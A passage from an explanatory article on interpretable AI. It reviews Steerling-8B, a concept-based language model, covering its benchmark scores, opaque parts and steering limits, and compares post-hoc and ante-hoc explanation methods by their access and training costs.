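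| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling scores about six points (11%) below the other models' average of 57.8. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, Steerling scores 33.6, nearly 12 points (26%) below the others' average of 45.4.

The concepts may not be responsible for all of this. The models differ in data and design, and the team made mistakes that had little to do with interpretability. Its training data contained little mathematics and code, and it hid too many words late in training, which reduced scores on a test of general knowledge. A second training stage repaired much of the damage.

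The decision to keep the remainder, $\varepsilon$, is more direct evidence of a trade-off. Without it, the concepts would have accounted for the entire prediction, but removing it from a smaller test model reduced performance too much.

### What stays opaque

Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of Steerling. The decomposition begins after an ordinary neural network has processed the text and set the activity of each concept. A user can see that "football" contributed 2.0 to the score, but not how the network computed that concept's activity. About 96% of the parameters lie outside the concept module.

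Unknown concepts are also hard to interpret. There are three for every named one, and their meanings don't come from the library. According to Madsen and colleagues, the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the prediction before instruction training and 89.3% afterwards. But these figures count named and unknown concepts together, so a model that relied entirely on unknown concepts would score 100%. The measure of overlap between the two groups also got worse during instruction training, rising from 1.55 to 2.86.

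Even if every concept had a name, a reader would have a lot to add up. The final version uses up to 32 named and 128 unknown concepts for each piece of text, and people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study of apartment prices struggled with eight weights.

An early version of Steerling showed that naming a concept doesn't guarantee control over it. When the team added a concept's vector to the network's earlier layers, some of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how much the team scaled up the vector. The model hadn't been trained on such changes, and further training on them made steering work better. This supports the condition that training should prepare a model for the changes its explanations describe.

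The team also claims that its fixed interface limits the variation between training runs, since every run uses the same concept library, additive formula, and mask to represent a missing word. It bases this claim on the design rather than on a comparison of attributions from repeated runs. Each run also learns its own unknown concepts, so an unknown concept in one model may have no counterpart in another.

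### Who can build it in

The approaches make very different demands on whoever wants the explanation.

| Approach | Access needed | Extra training | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP | Queries to the model, and background cases for SHAP | None | None |
| Gradient methods | The weights | None | None |
| Training with hidden inputs | The weights and suitable data | Fine-tuning | Possible |
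| RAGE | Labelled graphs and control of training | About 16 times as long per pass as GIN on Lactam | About as accurate as GIN |
| Steerling-8B | A corpus labelled with concepts and control of training | Training from scratch | Below the average of similar-sized models |

Post-hoc methods need new computation for every explanation, and SHAP or GNNExplainer can be slow, so these methods may take more computation overall than they first appear to. An ante-hoc model requires most of its work only once. Steerling's main training run used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days, in addition to the labelling of 11 billion passages. For a developer who was going to train a language model anyway, only part of this work would be extra, and the labels could be reused.

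Most organisations use networks that somebody else has already trained, and many can only send queries to them. Madsen and colleagues point out that companies making insurance and lending decisions often lack the expertise to build their own interpretable networks, so they choose between simple models that perform worse and ready-made black boxes. Supporters of interpretable models reply that choosing black boxes is short-sighted, because unexplained mistakes can damage a business and the law may eventually require better explanations.

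If an organisation has the weights of an existing network, fine-tuning is a possible compromise. Hiding parts of the input during fine-tuning can make deletion tests meaningful without a new architecture, and it takes far less training than starting again. The Guide Labs team says its conditions apply to fine-tuning too, but with weaker guarantees, because fine-tuning has to reshape what the network has already learned. If an organisation can only query the network, its realistic choices are a post-hoc explanation, direct tests of the network's decisions, or a transparent system such as Leonelli's that makes the decision instead.
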